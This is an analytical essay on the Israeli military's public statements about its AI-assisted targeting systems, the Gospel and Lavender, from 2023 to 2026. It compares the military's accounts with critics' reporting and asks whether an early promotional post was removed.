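By the end of 2026, critics no longer needed the post to make their case. *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible* (Ben Daniel, 2026) begins with a reported exchange about 48 hours into the war. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu asked why the air force had struck only 1,500 targets and not 5,000, and the chief of staff, Herzi Halevi, answered that the army did not have 5,000 approved targets. Ben Daniel writes that the shortage had disappeared a month later, and credits AI with helping to end it. +972 had been more tentative in 2023. The directorate's modest count of new targets still makes it hard to say how much of the increase came from software and how much from looser rules.

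Ben Daniel's legal argument is more robust because it would hold even if analysts had carefully reviewed every one of the Gospel's recommendations. The laws of war apply to each attack separately, so an army can approve thousands of strikes, each defensible on its own, without anyone judging the total number of deaths. A human signature on each strike therefore reveals "remarkably little" about the scale of the killing.

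## What the Israeli military said afterwards, and whether the post was removed

For seven months after the November post, the IDF said little in public about how the Gospel worked. In June 2024, it described the system again, in far more modest language.

### The first responses

The first formal questions about the Gospel came from the Association for Civil Rights in Israel (ACRI), which sent a letter and a freedom of information request on 10 December 2023. ACRI's *Examining the use of "The Gospel" System* notes that the army itself had told the public it was relying on the system in the war.

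NPR published its report four days later. The IDF had not directly answered Brumfiel's questions, so he used the November post for the military's account. In his report, the clearest defence of the human check came from Blaise Misztal of JINSA, who said, "This isn't just an automatic system", and that an analyst reviewed whatever it flagged.

The IDF said more in April 2024, in response to a new accusation about a different system, Lavender. In *‘Lavender’*, Abraham (2024) cited six intelligence officers who had served in the war. They said that the system had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants, and that officers treated its output "as if it were a human decision". They also said that in the first weeks of the war the army did not require anyone to examine the raw intelligence behind a name, although it knew that about one in ten names was an error.

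The IDF replied the same evening, two days after an Israeli missile killed seven aid workers in Gaza. According to The Washington Times (2024), it denied on its website that it used AI to identify "terrorist operatives" or to predict who might be one. It said information systems were "merely tools for analysts". The Indian news site ThePrint also reported that the IDF called what the analysts used a "database".

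This denial concerned people, so it did not affect what the IDF had written in November about the Gospel. It is also hard to reconcile with other accounts. In February 2023, the head of Unit 8200's AI centre had described a tool that ranked the contacts of known operatives. In December 2024, three people familiar with Lavender told The Washington Post that it scored each person on how likely they were to belong to Hamas or Islamic Jihad. The Jerusalem Post, summarising that investigation, reported that a score could rise if, for example, someone often changed phone number or shared a WhatsApp group with a known militant. Such a score is a prediction in the ordinary sense of the word, although the IDF could argue that it is not an identification, because an analyst still has to decide.

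### The 2024 explanation

On 18 June 2024, the IDF published an English page called "The IDF's Use of Data Technologies in Intelligence Processing". The quotations here are from the version last updated in October 2026. The IDF extended its April defence of Lavender to the Gospel, calling both systems "merely tools" that help analysts cross-reference existing intelligence. It rejected two media claims as "completely false": that the systems use AI to select targets autonomously, and that forces use them to strike in breach of international law.

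The IDF set out the procedure in more detail than it had in November:

1. The Gospel combines data from separate datasets and suggests physical objects that are more likely to have a link to an armed group.
2. An analyst examines the basis for the suggestion and decides whether the object meets the legal definition of a military objective.
3. An authorised intelligence officer approves the target.
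4. An operational commander, who is not one of the officers who identified the target, decides whether to strike it.

According to the IDF, binding Intelligence Directorate procedures govern how targets are identified, and separate procedures govern attacks. Before each strike, officers must weigh the expected military advantage against the expected civilian harm, and they may not approve strikes by category. The tools cannot be the sole basis for identifying a target and cannot "select or generate targets on their own".

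The November post left open whether analysts see the software's recommendation before making their own judgement. This account shows that they do, because the purpose of the Gospel is to direct their attention. When the IDF says that the analyst examines a suggestion "independently", it means that the analyst goes back to the evidence. The analyst already knows what the software recommended, so the temptation to agree with it remains.

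The IDF is less clear about how much evidence an analyst needs. It requires a thorough examination, but tells analysts to consult further sources only "to the extent additional sources are relevant". In some cases, then, an analyst might review only the material on which the Gospel's suggestion was based. The IDF does not mention the traditional rule of two independent sources, but may still apply it.

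The IDF also describes what its rules require, while its critics' sources described what officers did. It says that the tools reduce the risk of error but gives no figures to support this, or for how long analysts spend on a suggestion, how many they reject or how often the Gospel is wrong. On Lavender, the accounts also conflict about the rules. Abraham's sources said that the army had given officers sweeping approval to adopt the system's lists, while the IDF writes that the regulations "in force" do not let technology identify targets in place of people. Read strictly, the IDF's wording does not rule out a looser instruction in October 2023.

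In December 2023, Heidy Khlaaf, an engineer at the security firm Trail of Bits, told Brumfiel that if the system failed, those responsible could be the analyst who accepted the recommendation, the programmers, or the officers who gathered the training data. The IDF's explanation makes the analyst responsible for the identification and the commander for the strike, but does not cover the responsibility of the people who build the software or choose its data.

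The explanation also covers only part of the software that officers reportedly used. Two of The Washington Post's sources said data-mining programs combined drone footage with mobile phone signals to help estimate how many civilians a strike might harm. The Jerusalem Post repeated this account. The IDF says only that officers assess civilian harm using "all reasonably available information". If the sources are right, software influences the decision to strike as well as the search for targets, and an error in the estimate could lead a commander to approve an attack that the rules prohibit.

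Human Rights Watch's *Questions and Answers* (2024), published in September, found that four digital tools the IDF used in Gaza relied on faulty data and inexact approximations "to inform military actions". This objection applies even if the IDF's account is accurate, since bad information can still mislead an analyst who makes every decision. RUSI had found no indication that the IDF had a process for correcting a model while it was in operational use. The IDF says that it regularly updates Lavender's database and verifies the data, but that is different from correcting how a program draws conclusions from the data.

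### Comparing the November post with the 2024 explanation

The table compares the two texts on four points. The wording of the November post comes from the English translation in Defense Mirror.

| Point | November post | 2024 explanation |
|---|---|---|
| What the system does | Helps to "produce targets" and "produces a recommendation" | "Suggests" objects for the analyst to research |
| AI | Works "with the help of artificial intelligence" | "Big data processing"; the IDF does not call the Gospel AI |
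| Speed | "Fast pace"; "rapid and automatic extraction" of intelligence | "Efficient" and "effective"; no claim that it is fast |
| Human role | A match with a person's identification is the goal | An analyst must identify the target and an officer must approve it |

The two texts differ greatly in tone but do not contradict each other on what the Gospel does. In November, the IDF wrote that the system allowed the use of automatic tools to produce targets, and that the system itself produced a recommendation. In 2024, it denied that the tools could generate targets "on their own". Both statements can be true if analysts turn the software's recommendations into targets.

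The IDF also did not retract its statement that the Gospel uses AI. On the 2024 page, it uses the term "artificial intelligence" only when describing the media's claims, and the abbreviation "AI" only in a question about whether AI independently selects targets. It answers no to that question, but a system can use AI without selecting targets independently. The term "big data processing" covers both simple database searches and machine learning, so it does not show whether the Gospel uses AI.

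By 2024, the IDF had stopped advertising speed and instead presented the tools as a way to make analysts better informed and more precise. This changed the emphasis without denying that the tools were fast, since efficient processing may still be fast.

The IDF made a stronger claim than before only about the human role. The post described a complete match only as a goal, whereas the IDF said in its 2024 explanation that an analyst's examination and a second person's approval were required. The explanation does not establish whether this requirement was already in place in November 2023 or whether analysts followed it.

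The IDF mainly denied that the systems select targets autonomously, a stronger claim than the Guardian and NPR had drawn from the post. NPR's Brumfiel did write loosely at first that the military said it was using AI "to select many of these targets in real-time". But his summary of the post left the decision to an analyst, and the Guardian also described the Gospel as making recommendations. Even the sources in Abraham's report on Lavender said that a person approved each target, though sometimes as a "rubber stamp". The IDF's denial could therefore be true even if, as its critics argued, the human check was often too brief to matter.

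### The October 2026 update and the film *NAZA*

The IDF last updated the explanation on 19 October 2026, but did not list its changes. Some of the text seems to date from 2024. The IDF still writes that the Gospel and Lavender have "recently received significant media attention", which fits the months after April 2024 much better than late 2026. The term "big data processing" was also in use by December 2024, when The Washington Post quoted it. The questions and answers at the end repeat the earlier sections in simpler words and could be a later addition, though this is a guess. Anyone quoting the page as evidence of what the IDF said in June 2024 needs a copy from that time.

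The update came 39 days after *NAZA*, a documentary about the killing of civilians in Gaza, premiered at the Venice film festival. The film's title is the Hebrew acronym for "collateral damage". Abraham and Szor (2026) write in *‘NAZA’* that they interviewed 24 Israeli soldiers for the film, most of them intelligence officers. One officer describes listening to families going about their lives and then giving clearance to bomb them.

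No source shows that the IDF revised the page in response to the film, though the timing might suggest it. The IDF does not mention *NAZA* on the page, and its comments there on media reports concern only the Gospel and Lavender. It could have revised the page for many other reasons.

The film's testimony bears on the IDF's statement that officers estimate civilian harm before each strike. Abraham and Szor agree that soldiers calculated how many innocent people were likely to die in each house. They conclude that the army knew what it was doing and killed civilians intentionally, which the IDF denies. Showing that officers made an estimate before every strike would not resolve this dispute, which also depends on how many deaths commanders were willing to accept and why.

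### Continued publicity about AI

The IDF and the Defence Ministry were still using "target factory" as a term of praise nearly five months after the IDF had begun to describe the Gospel more cautiously, as merely a tool. On 3 November 2024, Israel's president, defence minister and chief of staff presented the Israel Defense Prize to a project called "Target Factory". According to Israel Ministry of Defense's *Israel Defense Prize 2024 Awarded for Groundbreaking Defense Technologies* (2024), the air force, Military Intelligence and the military's computing branch built a system to plan targets and prepare strikes. The ministry credited "advanced algorithms and artificial intelligence" with making strikes more effective. This system does a different job from the Gospel, which the ministry did not mention.

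The following month, the IDF made a claim to The Washington Post similar to the one in the November post, saying that its tools had "minimised collateral damage" and made a "human-led process" more accurate. The published statement again included no figures.

In 2026, officers promoted the use of AI in the war with Iran. Ynet reported that a senior official said the pace, scope and precision of the strikes would have been impossible without automated tools to synchronise hundreds of actions at once. In CTech's *From drones to warnings*, a senior military official described AI systems for planning missions, detecting drones and warning civilians, and stressed that the IDF did not let AI make life-and-death decisions on its own. Ynet's *The bots struck at dawn* described "target factory" as the military's own term for how it found targets in Iran. The IDF was again advertising speed and scale,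 but now it usually added an assurance about human control.

### Was the November post removed?

The claim that the IDF removed the post is unproven. No journalist or human rights group is known to have documented a removal, and the IDF is not known to have announced one. The IDF might have wanted to take down a post that boasted about the Gospel if it had become more careful about the system, but a link that no longer opens does not prove that it did.

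Writers continued to cite the post after the criticism began. Human Rights Watch referred to what was very probably the same item in September 2024, three months after the IDF published its explanation. The Pakistani newspaper Dawn, in an article that also discusses Lavender, quoted the post's title and wording as confirmation that the IDF used the Gospel. These references do not prove that the original was still online, since the writers could have worked from a saved copy or an earlier news report.

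A dead link is weak evidence that a post was removed. The owner may have reorganised the site or renumbered its pages, or the server may be down or blocking foreign visitors or automated programs. The IDF's site also uses more than one form of address, so a link to one version of a page can fail while the same text remains available at another. For example, an IDF (2023) release of 17 November about a captured weapons site appears under an address for mobile devices.

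Dated archive copies would be stronger evidence that the post was removed if they showed it disappearing while neighbouring pages from the same weeks stayed up. They would not establish why it was gone, but an internal instruction or a statement from the IDF could.

Little in the IDF's later conduct suggests that it was trying to hide its earlier publicity. In the explanation, the IDF introduces the Gospel's first operational use in 2021 with the words "As previously published by the IDF", which draws attention to its past statements, though not specifically to the November post. Deleting the post would also have achieved little once English translations were circulating.
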